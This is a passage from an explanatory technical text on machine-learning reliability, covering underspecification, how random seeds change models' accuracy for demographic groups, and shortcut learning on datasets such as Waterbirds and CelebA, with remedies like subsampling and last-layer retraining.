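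A serious failure in the group therefore changes the overall score by less than its ordinary uncertainty. The comparison is slightly more precise when both models take the same test, because cases that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. But if one model is right and the other wrong on 100 of the 2,000 cases, the standard error of the difference is still about 0.5 points, as large as the effect of the group's failure. Scoring the group separately helps more. With 100 people in the group, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 3 points, so developers would probably notice a fall to 80%, though they couldn't measure it precisely.

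### When the data fix only one quantity

Underspecification doesn't depend on sampling noise. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. It divides a population of $N$ people into susceptible ($S$), infected ($I$) and recovered ($R$):

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\beta\frac{I}{N}S,\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\beta\frac{I}{N}S-\frac{I}{D},\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=\frac{I}{D}$$

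Here $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so $S\approx N$ and infections grow at a rate of $\beta-1/D$. We can estimate only that rate from early case counts, not $\beta$ and $D$ separately.

A transmission rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 a day. A transmission rate of 0.7 with 2 infectious days gives 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. In both cases infections double about every three and a half days. They stop rising once the susceptible population has fallen to $N/(\beta D)$, at which point each infected person infects on average one other. Solving the equations for that moment gives

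$$\frac{I_{\max}}{N}=1-\frac{1+\ln(\beta D)}{\beta D}$$

The product $\beta D$ is 3 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so infections peak at about 30% of the population in the first and 4.5% in the second. A hospital that planned for the second epidemic but faced the first would have prepared for less than a sixth of the patients.

When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the starting value of $D$ in the fitting procedure. More early case counts would not have helped. Epidemiologists solve the problem with other kinds of data, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious.

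Neural networks often have more adjustable numbers than training examples, so the training data leave even more undetermined. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple network whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers. When the network and dataset are very large, any two networks with different random draws have the same error on data from the training source, yet their predictions differ almost as much as that error allows. For each network, some small shift in the inputs triples its error but hardly affects the other network. Both would get the same score on an in-distribution test, so developers can't tell from the score which shift to worry about.

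### Retraining the same model

D'Amour and colleagues tested whether practical systems behave like this by retraining models several times, each time changing something that ought not to matter, usually the random seed. They confirmed that the retrained models scored nearly equally on the in-distribution test, then compared them on stress tests. Some of these split the test data by group, some used data from a changed source, and some altered individual inputs to see whether the prediction changed when it shouldn't. They looked for a wide spread among the models' results, since a uniform decline could have been a structural failure. Changing the seed reaches only a small part of the near-optimal set, so the method probably understates the problem.

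In a genetics experiment, D'Amour and colleagues varied the choice of features instead of the seed. They used polygenic risk scores, which add up the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, here eye pressure. Many variants tend to occur together, so researchers sort them into clusters and keep one from each. Using the UK Biobank, a large British health database, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores from different representatives of the same clusters. The scores were about equally accurate for British participants, but their accuracy varied far more for participants classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between accuracy in the two groups was 0.135, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Picking representatives with a standard tool gave slightly more accurate predictions than picking them at random for British participants, but no more accurate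 ones for the others.

Scores this close together are hard to rank, so some of the weakness in that correlation is unavoidable. But developers with only British data would have had no other basis for choosing a model.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

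| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Copies with almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs could differ by several points on corrupted ones. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict which copies would do well on corrupted ones, and a copy that did well on one kind of corruption did not reliably do well on another.

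### Cameras, skin types and occupations

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The models' AUROC varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. The new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the extra variation remained after the researchers allowed for the greater effect of chance in a smaller test (p = 0.007). Two of the models also gave equally reliable probabilities on the four familiar cameras but behaved quite differently on the new one. How well a model worked in a clinic with the new camera would therefore depend partly on the random seed used in training.

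Ten models for classifying skin conditions had similar overall accuracy, but their accuracy varied more within some skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (the palest) to type VI (the darkest). To check whether chance could explain this, the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels among the images many times and measured how much the models' accuracy varied within the random groups. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that produced at least as much variation as the real groups.

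| Skin type | Test images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only the variation on type IV looked systematic. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory, which is fair because four independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time by chance. The 109 images of type V are too few to show whether the models really differ on that skin type. The experiment gives only weak evidence that the seed changes accuracy by skin type.

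The language experiments used BERT, a Google language model with 340 million parameters. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained it on general text with five different random seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times for each task, which gave 100 models per task. In one task, the models rated how similar two sentences are, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with people's. For each occupation, the researchers then measured the difference between the models' similarity ratings when a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" was paired with "a woman is walking" and when it was paired with "a man is walking". The correlation between this difference and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models.

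In a second task, identifying whom a pronoun refers to, the models' accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 among models of different types, so changing the seed made about as much difference as changing the type of model. More accurate models did not rely noticeably more on gender, which suggests that accuracy did not require this shortcut. Models with the same pretraining seed tended to resemble each other, especially in the pronoun task. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's pretrained model may therefore inherit associations that the test score does not show.

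D'Amour and colleagues found similar results in two other language tests. When models judged whether one sentence follows from another, their accuracy differed by no more than about a point on the usual test but by much more on sentences designed to defeat superficial cues. On a benchmark of stereotypes, the five pretrained versions differed more on individual kinds of stereotype than on the overall score.

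Their last experiment used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Fifteen models, built from three network designs with five seeds each, predicted sudden kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead and had similar test scores. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. These changes mostly affect traces of hospital routine, such as when staff take blood, and they reduced the models' performance by different amounts. Two models that differed only in their seed mostly changed their decisions for different patients. If a hospital changed its routine, the seed could therefore affect which patients' kidney injuries the software missed.

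### Two models of prostate cancer survival

The choice of algorithm can matter as well as the seed. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, studied 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer in the United States. They trained models to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment. Clinicians expect the predicted chance of survival to stay level or fall as cancer stage rises, other things being equal. A neural network and a model made of decision trees, trained on the same data, gave quite different curves of predicted survival by stage, and both curves rose at some point, contrary to that expectation.

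The make-up of the data is a plausible explanation. The average stage was 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3, so at most about one patient in ten could have been a full stage or more from 2. A model's curve can be badly wrong for these patients with little effect on its average score.

Vallon and colleagues asked clinicians which features should push the prediction in only one direction and built the answers into the decision-tree model as constraints. The constrained model performed as well as the original, as one would expect if the near-optimal set already contained a model with a sensible curve and the data did not favor it. The researchers also showed clinicians how both models reached their predictions for individual patients. The clinicians noticed the difference more readily when the two models handled a patient very differently, so a review could easily miss milder disagreements.

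### Why small groups' results vary most

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, looked for the source of the variation. They trained a small neural network 50 times on US census data to predict who earns over $50,000. They measured fairness by averaging the gaps between men and women in the true positive rate and the false positive rate. This measure varied widely between runs, while the overall score barely changed.

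Most of the variation came from the order in which the network saw the training examples. When the researchers fixed this order and changed only the network's starting values, the gaps in different runs rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.94. The correlation was 0.04 when they fixed the starting values and changed the order.

A network adjusts its parameters after each small batch of training examples. The latest batches can change predictions that are close to the decision boundary, and predictions are less certain for groups with few examples. High-earning women were the smallest group in the data, and the share of them whose prediction changed at some point late in training was almost twice that of any other group.

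Ganesh and colleagues then changed the data order deliberately, giving trained networks one more pass through the same data with equal numbers of high- and low-earning women in the last batches. This reduced the gap about as much as established methods for reducing bias. An order with three low-earning women for every high-earning one widened the gap. Overall performance changed little in either case. Both orders used the same examples, so a representative dataset alone does not determine how well a network will perform for each group.

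### How much of the variation is noise?

Much of the apparent difference in accuracy between seeds may come from which examples happen to be in the test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart on the test. But when Jordan split the test images into two halves, the runs in the top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. The standard deviation between runs was 0.15 points on the test but only about 0.03 points in true accuracy on the source, so the networks made nearly the same number of mistakes there, though on different images.

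For yes-or-no tasks, Jordan derives a formula for the variation to expect between equally good models:

$$\text{variance of the test error}\approx\frac{\text{error rate}}{2n}$$

The formula assumes that the retrained models are calibrated as a set, so that when 30% of them answer "yes", for example, "yes" is correct about 30% of the time. If that also holds within a group of 100 people with a 10% error rate, the standard deviation between runs is about 2.2 points. The accuracies of ten equally good models on that group would then typically span about 7 points by chance. A developer who sees such a span has no evidence that one model is better for the group, and would gain nothing by picking the highest scorer.

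The objection is strong when the test and the future users come from the same source, but weaker under distribution shift. Jordan retrained a classifier 1,000 times and estimated that its true accuracy had a standard deviation across runs of 0.03 points on ordinary photographs and 0.26 on sketches of the same kinds of object. D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in their image classifiers. Chance could explain the variation on ordinary photographs (p = 0.20 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT) but not the variation on objects in unusual settings (p = 0.002 and below 0.001).

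Whether a random seed that produces a strong model on one test set also does so on new data depends partly on the task. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) scored models on two test sets by how often a small change to the input provably would not alter the model's answer. The correlation between scores on the two sets was at least 0.97 for handwritten digits but as low as 0.31 for images of Mars.

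Two models can be equally accurate for a group and still treat individual members differently, so decisions can be arbitrary even without a performance gap. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary photographs and 51% of those with unusual settings. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the seed. The networks were similarly accurate, but the explanations for their predictions on the same case often conflicted. A lender that retrains its model might therefore refuse an applicant for a new reason, or reverse its decision, although nothing about the applicant has changed.

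### Speech recognition, one seed at a time

The best recent evidence on groups comes from Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. They fine-tuned a speech recognition system built on a 2-billion-parameter language model six times on 460 hours of recorded audiobooks, with a different random seed each time. On other audiobook recordings, the six runs' word error rates (roughly, the share of words they got wrong) were within 0.04 points of each other. On Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings, the rates were up to 8.57 points apart. The run with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice.

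On a second dataset that records speakers' ethnicity, the system had its highest error rate on Black speakers, and that rate varied by 4.68 points across the six runs. The 95% confidence interval from a single run was only 1.76 points wide, because it accounts for the choice of test recordings but not for randomness in training. Researchers usually report only this interval. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning a language model for a language with little training data, similarly found that training added about twice as much variance as the choice of test questions.

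Ginjala and colleagues tested whether the variation between seeds was noise by enlarging their set of accented speech from 2,333 recordings to 8,998. They measured the ratio of the worst-served accent's error rate to the best-served accent's. The ratio's confidence interval became nine times narrower, but its standard deviation between seeds hardly changed, going from 1.27 to 1.22. If the variation had come from having too few recordings, it would have shrunk as well.

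However, the seeds with a high ratio on accents mostly did worse overall, and only 4% of the variation remained after the researchers accounted for overall error. The gap between ethnic groups, measured relative to overall error, kept 81% of its variation after the same adjustment, so it is better evidence than the accent results that a seed can harm one group in particular. But the researchers could not enlarge the test for ethnicity in the same way.

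Ginjala and colleagues also compared the effect of the seed with that of a design choice, how far the system compresses the audio. The seed explained 85% of the variation in the ethnicity gap, and compression explained 8%. For gaps by gender and age, compression explained about 90%. Seeds are therefore not always the main cause, but they can hide the difference between two designs. If two systems are trained once each, their ethnicity gaps, divided by their overall error rates, must differ by more than 0.30 to exceed what seeds alone can produce. They warn that six runs give only a rough estimate of this threshold.

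Evidence from pretrained language models is harder to interpret. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared ten versions of a 410-million-parameter model that differed only in their random seed. Their benchmark measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to an altered version of it. The overall score varied by 3.94 points between seeds, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44.

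The larger figure may be mostly noise. It equals 14 answers out of 72, so the category probably contains very few sentence pairs. If ten models answered 72 questions by tossing coins, their scores would typically span about 18 points. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same family of models, also attributed the large variation in gender-bias scores to unreliable benchmarks. Its models had similar average accuracy but agreed only moderately on individual questions, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

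### Whether larger models vary less

Larger models don't reliably vary less from copy to copy. In the image experiments, the larger model, BiT, was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test. Its copies varied less than ResNet-50's on pixelated images, but more on images with altered contrast and on objects in unusual settings. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, which is known to be unstable to fine-tune.

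Two recent studies of average performance also disagree on whether variation between seeds shrinks as models get larger. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code, using three seeds for each. The standard deviation in accuracy was about 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters and no more than about 0.5 at 32 billion. *The FID Lottery* (2026) examined image generators and found that the variation stayed at about 1–2% of the average quality score at every model size. Neither study measured differences between groups of people.

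Ginjala and colleagues repeated part of their speech experiment with a model that had 8 billion parameters. Results from three seeds spanned 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 points on Common Voice. The smaller model's six runs spanned 8.57 points, and three runs usually span about two-thirds of the range of six, so the larger model probably did vary less. It still varied far more on unfamiliar speech than on the kind of speech it had trained on.

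Additional data had a clearer effect. After the researchers added more varied recordings, bringing the training set to 960 hours, the seed mattered more than compression in only 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23. Quantity alone doesn't explain the improvement, because going from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings had increased the variation between seeds by about a third. The threshold for a meaningful difference in the ethnicity gap also fell only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.28.

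Most developers of large models cannot afford to repeat a full training run many times. Ganesh and colleagues found a way to estimate the variation from a single run. Across 200 epochs (passes through the data) late in that run, the gap between men and women varied in almost the same way as it did across 200 separate runs. Developers could therefore save copies of the model during training and compare their results for each group. The method worked for small networks that went through the same data hundreds of times, but it may not work for large language models, which see much of their training text only once or a few times.

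## How shortcuts leave minority cases misclassified

Random seeds explain only some of the differences between equally accurate models. Whatever the seed, training tends to favour a shortcut that is easy to detect and predicts the label for most training examples, such as the ink in the mole photographs. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*.

Much of the research uses a dataset called Waterbirds, in which a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Its makers cut the birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds of water or land. In the training data, 95% of the birds are on a matching background.

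| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that used only the background would get 4,555 of these 4,795 images right, and about 95% of any held-out images with the same mix. It would misclassify every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Each group here combines a label (bird type) with an attribute (background), and the minority groups are the ones where the shortcut gives the wrong label.

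In a second dataset, CelebA, the task is to say whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. In the training data, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can use gender as a shortcut. Blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs.

Such shortcuts lower the average loss quickly. In Waterbirds, learning to recognise water lowers the loss on 95% of the images at once. Most images then have a low loss, so only the other 240 contribute much to training the model on what the birds look like.

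A network may also come to rely on a feature because it is simple, a tendency known as *simplicity bias*. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognise, such as a car or a truck, in the bottom half. In one version of the training data, either half alone always indicated the right label. The network relied only on the digit, and when the halves conflicted in the test, its worst-group accuracy was 0%. An in-distribution test could not have revealed this, because the halves never conflicted in the training source. When they conflicted in 1% or 5% of the training images, the network also learned to recognise the bottom half.

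### Perfect on the training examples, wrong on new ones

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied how a model's size affects its reliance on shortcuts. An *overparameterised* model is larger than necessary to classify every training example correctly. Such models usually have lower average error on new data than smaller models, and the researchers asked whether they also have lower error on the worst-served group.

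They trained most of their models with a loss that gives small groups more weight:

$$\hat R_{\text{reweight}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Here $\hat p_{g_i}$ is the share of training examples in the same group as example $i$. Dividing by it gives each group the same total weight, so in CelebA one photograph of a blond man counts as much as about 52 photographs of non-blond women.

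For CelebA, the researchers trained a ten-layer neural network and varied its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed the images through a fixed pretrained network, formed between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of its outputs, and trained a simple classifier on these combinations.

| | Worst-group error in training | Worst-group error on new images |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
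| CelebA, large networks | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 combinations | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, large models | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average error on new images fell as the models grew, but the large CelebA networks misclassified most new photographs of blond men, even though they classified every one in the training set correctly. Sagawa and colleagues describe this as *memorising* the minority examples, which means fitting them through incidental details that don't help with new cases. A developer who checked only each group's training error would miss the problem.

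Larger models are not always worse for minority groups. Without the extra weights, worst-group error was high at every model size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. The extra weights helped small models but lost much of their effect in large ones. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) confirmed that larger models did no worse on the worst group under ordinary training. On Waterbirds, a pretrained 152-layer network had a worst-group error about 18% lower than an 18-layer one.

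### Counting what a model must memorise

To find out why large models preferred the shortcut, Sagawa and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 3,000 examples, each with a label and an attribute that can be +1 or −1. The attribute matches the label in 90% of the examples. In each example, 100 numbers carry the true signal, each equal to the label plus random noise with a variance of 100. Another 100 numbers carry the shortcut, each equal to the attribute plus random noise with a variance of only 1.

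A rule based on the shortcut misfits fewer examples than one based on the true signal. Averaging the 100 true-signal numbers reduces the variance of the noise from 100 to 1, so the average has the wrong sign with probability $\Phi(-1)\approx 15.9\%$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A rule based on the true signal therefore misfits about 476 of the 3,000 examples. Averaging the shortcut numbers reveals the attribute almost perfectly, so a rule based on the shortcut misfits only the 300 examples whose attribute contradicts their label.

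| Share of examples that fit the shortcut | Misfits using the shortcut | Misfits using the true signal |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 300 | 476 |
| 84% | 480 | 476 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 476 |

A model that fits every training example has to memorise the examples its main rule gets wrong. With a 90:10 split between groups, the shortcut leaves 176 fewer examples to memorise than the true signal does. But on new data, the shortcut misclassifies nearly everyone in the minority, while the true signal misclassifies about 16% of every group. With equal groups, the shortcut leaves three times as many examples to memorise as the true signal.

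The experiments followed this pattern. With a 90:10 split, worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones. When the groups were equal in size, large models did better than small ones. Replacing the shortcut numbers with pure noise also removed the harm from greater size, which is good evidence that the shortcut caused it.

The count only illustrates the argument. It compares two rules that each use one feature, but a trained model can combine both features. This may be why large models got about 55% of the minority wrong rather than nearly all of it. The count also depends on the assumption that training tends to minimise memorisation.

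Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of that preference for a linear classifier, which adds up its inputs after multiplying each by a weight. The inputs are one true feature, one shortcut and a large number of noise features. With enough noise features, each example has a nearly unique noise pattern. The classifier can memorise an example by giving weight to its pattern, with almost no effect on other predictions, but each memorised example adds to the sum of the squared weights, $\lVert w\rVert^2$. Standard training without a penalty on large weights tends towards the classifier that fits everything with the smallest $\lVert w\rVert^2$. Some classifier that uses the shortcut and ignores the true feature satisfies the first bound below, and every classifier that fits the data without the shortcut satisfies the second:

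$$\lVert w_{\text{shortcut}}\rVert^2\le\gamma_1^2+\frac{\gamma_2\,n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}},\qquad \lVert w_{\text{true}}\rVert^2\ge\frac{\gamma_3\,n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

The $\gamma$ terms are constants, $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples, $n$ is the total number of examples, and $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ is the overall size of the noise. The penalty for using the shortcut grows with $n_{\min}$, while the penalty for avoiding it grows with $n$.

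The full theorem also covers classifiers that mix the two features. Under the theorem, worst-group error is very likely to be at least two-thirds when there are enough noise features. The proof assumes a nearly noiseless shortcut, a noisy true feature, at least 100 minority examples and at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority one. The reweighted classifier's worst-group error can stay below a quarter under similarly extreme conditions if there are no noise features and data is unlimited.

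In Waterbirds, the majority outnumbers the minority by only 19 to 1. The theorem therefore proves that the mechanism can occur, but not that it explains the results on photographs. Sagawa and colleagues note that a model might also avoid the true signal because the signal is complex, even if it contains little noise.

### Why discarding data worked when extra weight did not

Once a model fits a training example with confidence, the loss on that example is close to zero, and multiplying it by a group weight of 52 changes almost nothing. In the linear case, long enough training leads to the classifier with the smallest coefficients that fits every example by a minimum margin. This requirement doesn't depend on the group's weight, so training leads to the same classifier with or without the extra weight.

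Discarding majority examples changes the result because the model no longer has to fit them. If we cut the majority in the artificial dataset from 2,700 examples to 300, 600 examples remain. The shortcut still misclassifies the 300 minority examples, but the true signal now misclassifies only about 95 of the 600, so a model that relies on the true signal has fewer examples to memorise.

Sagawa and colleagues randomly discarded examples until every group was the same size as the smallest one, a method known as *subsampling*. This left 3.4% of the CelebA photographs. The table compares the results with those of the other methods.

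| Training method on CelebA | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, large network | 4.6% | over 50% |
| Extra weight for small groups, small network | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Subsampling, large network | 11.1% | 15.1% |

Subsampling raised average error by 6.5 percentage points compared with ordinary training, or about 65 more errors among 1,000 people with the same mix as the training data. Only eight or nine of those people would be blond men, and subsampling would prevent perhaps three errors among them. Subsampling is therefore worse by average accuracy on the original population, but it limits how high average error can go in populations with a different mix. If each group's error rate stays the same, average error cannot exceed 15.1% for any mix of these four groups, whereas with ordinary training it could reach 50%.

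Giving minority examples extra weight can still work if developers prevent the model from fitting every training example. They can do this with *regularisation*, here a penalty on large parameter values. Strong regularisation lowered worst-group error in large reweighted models but raised their average error. On CelebA, the reweighted model with the lowest worst-group error was still a small network.

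### Simple balancing and its limits

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared several methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, CivilComments and MultiNLI. In CivilComments, a model has to recognise toxic online comments, and the shortcut is the mention of an identity such as race or religion. In MultiNLI, it has to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the shortcut is a negation such as "never". The researchers tried 50 combinations of settings for each method. The last column below shows how much worst-group accuracy fell when they allowed only weak regularisation and did not stop training early.

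| Method | Average worst-group accuracy | Loss without these safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 9.4 points |
| Sampling small groups more often | 78.4% | 12 points |
| Subsampling | 78.8% | 1.5 points |
| Minimising the worst group's loss | 80.5% | 10.3 points |

Subsampling was nearly as accurate as the most complex method and took about a seventh of the time per pass through the data. It also depended least on the safeguards, as expected from the memorisation argument. Oversampling small groups worked best when training stopped early. By that point the model has trained on the minority examples many times but on only some of the majority ones, which makes the method similar to subsampling.

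MultiNLI was an exception. Minimising the worst group's loss gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.0% there, compared with 68.9% for subsampling. Only about 7% of its sentence pairs contain a negation, so the shortcut helps with few cases, yet removing it by equalising the groups discards more than 95% of the data. Subsampling makes more sense when the shortcut is dominant and the task is easy enough to learn from a small dataset.

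How developers choose among trained models can matter as much as the training method. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average accuracy rather than worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. With ordinary training on CelebA, Idrissi and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 79.7%, while Kirichenko and colleagues report 46.9%. Both studies used the same type of pretrained network, but only Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by worst-group accuracy, which probably explains much of the gap.

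Developers who don't know the groups can balance the labels, for example by training on equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that this can lower worst-group accuracy. Accuracy fell when they removed landbirds to match the number of waterbirds, which left only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. It rose in CelebA, where blond hair is the rarer label and balancing therefore keeps every blond man. Giving the rarer label extra weight, or sampling it more often, helped at first on CelebA and CivilComments, but the benefit disappeared as training continued.

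### Retraining only the last layer

A network can detect the true signal even when its answers depend on the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and then replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on the usual data had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on grey ones. For a network trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

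That suggested a repair that takes little compute. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer, using a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. They call this method deep feature reweighting.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy before | After | Average accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
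| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points. The method needs group labels only for the small retraining set. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) described last-layer retraining as the state of the art.

Earlier experiments had suggested that retraining the last layer might help even if the new data were as unbalanced as the old. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples from 1:20 to 1:1 in both the original training data and the retraining data. Retraining clearly helped only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original data, and it reduced worst-group accuracy when they were less balanced. Methods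 that seemed to succeed without group labels had balanced the groups indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to examples the first model got wrong.

The repair also works only if the earlier layers represent the true signal. In the two-part images, Kirichenko and colleagues could not recover the car-or-truck signal with high accuracy when the digit had predicted the label perfectly in training. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and concluded that it can improve the worst group's accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to shortcuts.

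### Do large pretrained models still take shortcuts?

Pretraining on broad data gives a model useful features before it is trained on a biased dataset. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters and found that larger ones usually had higher worst-group accuracy, but only with a suitable method of balancing the labels. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), DeBERTa, a newer language model, had much higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI than BERT. However, *AGRO* (2022) reports that larger and better-pretrained models improved both average and worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, but the gap between them stayed the same.

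The memorisation argument applies less directly to pretrained models such as BERT. It concerns models that fit every training example, and LaBonte and colleagues found that BERT never did so on MultiNLI. But a model that memorises nothing can still learn misleading associations from its pretraining data, and recent studies mostly test for these.

Several papers examine CLIP, a family of models that match images to written descriptions and can classify images without further training. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports a correction that raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by an average of 32.3 points, so the uncorrected models must have done badly on that group. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) found that the background mattered more than the bird in all four Waterbirds groups. In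 CelebA, the person mattered more than the background, but the models could still be using a shortcut, because the signs of gender are part of the person.

Other evidence is more favourable to CLIP. In *From What to How* (2025), misleading visual cues affected CLIP less than linear classifiers, and larger versions did better still, though CLIP was much worse with ambiguous words and with text inside images. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) re-examined a benchmark of animal photographs on which CLIP's errors had been attributed mainly to backgrounds, and traced them instead to unusual viewpoints, differences in scale and confusion between similar categories. A drop in accuracy on a new background therefore does not prove a shortcut unless the rest of the image stays the same.

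Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for shortcuts in models that answer questions about images. They started with 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers narrowed these to 194 errors that a misleading feature might explain, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. For each error, the researchers generated ten images with the feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by at least 30 points.

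Fifteen models then answered these questions. On the original images, the best scored 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On the generated images with the misleading feature, scores ranged from 23% to 51%, compared with 64% to 85% on a random sample of ordinary questions. These scores are low partly because the researchers selected cases that had misled GPT-4o and at least one of the three models. But the other twelve models were not used in the selection, and each still scored at least 30 points lower on the generated images than on ordinary questions. Shortcuts persisted in these cases but are not necessarily common, since the 124 cases make up only about 1% of the errors the researchers started with. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

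Warning the models about misleading features helped somewhat, raising GPT-4o's accuracy on the original images from 16% to 42%. Fine-tuning one open model on generated images raised its accuracy from 35.2% to 78.4% on shortcuts it had not been trained on, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by about 14 points. Yang and colleagues infer that the model had relied on shortcuts to answer some ordinary questions correctly.

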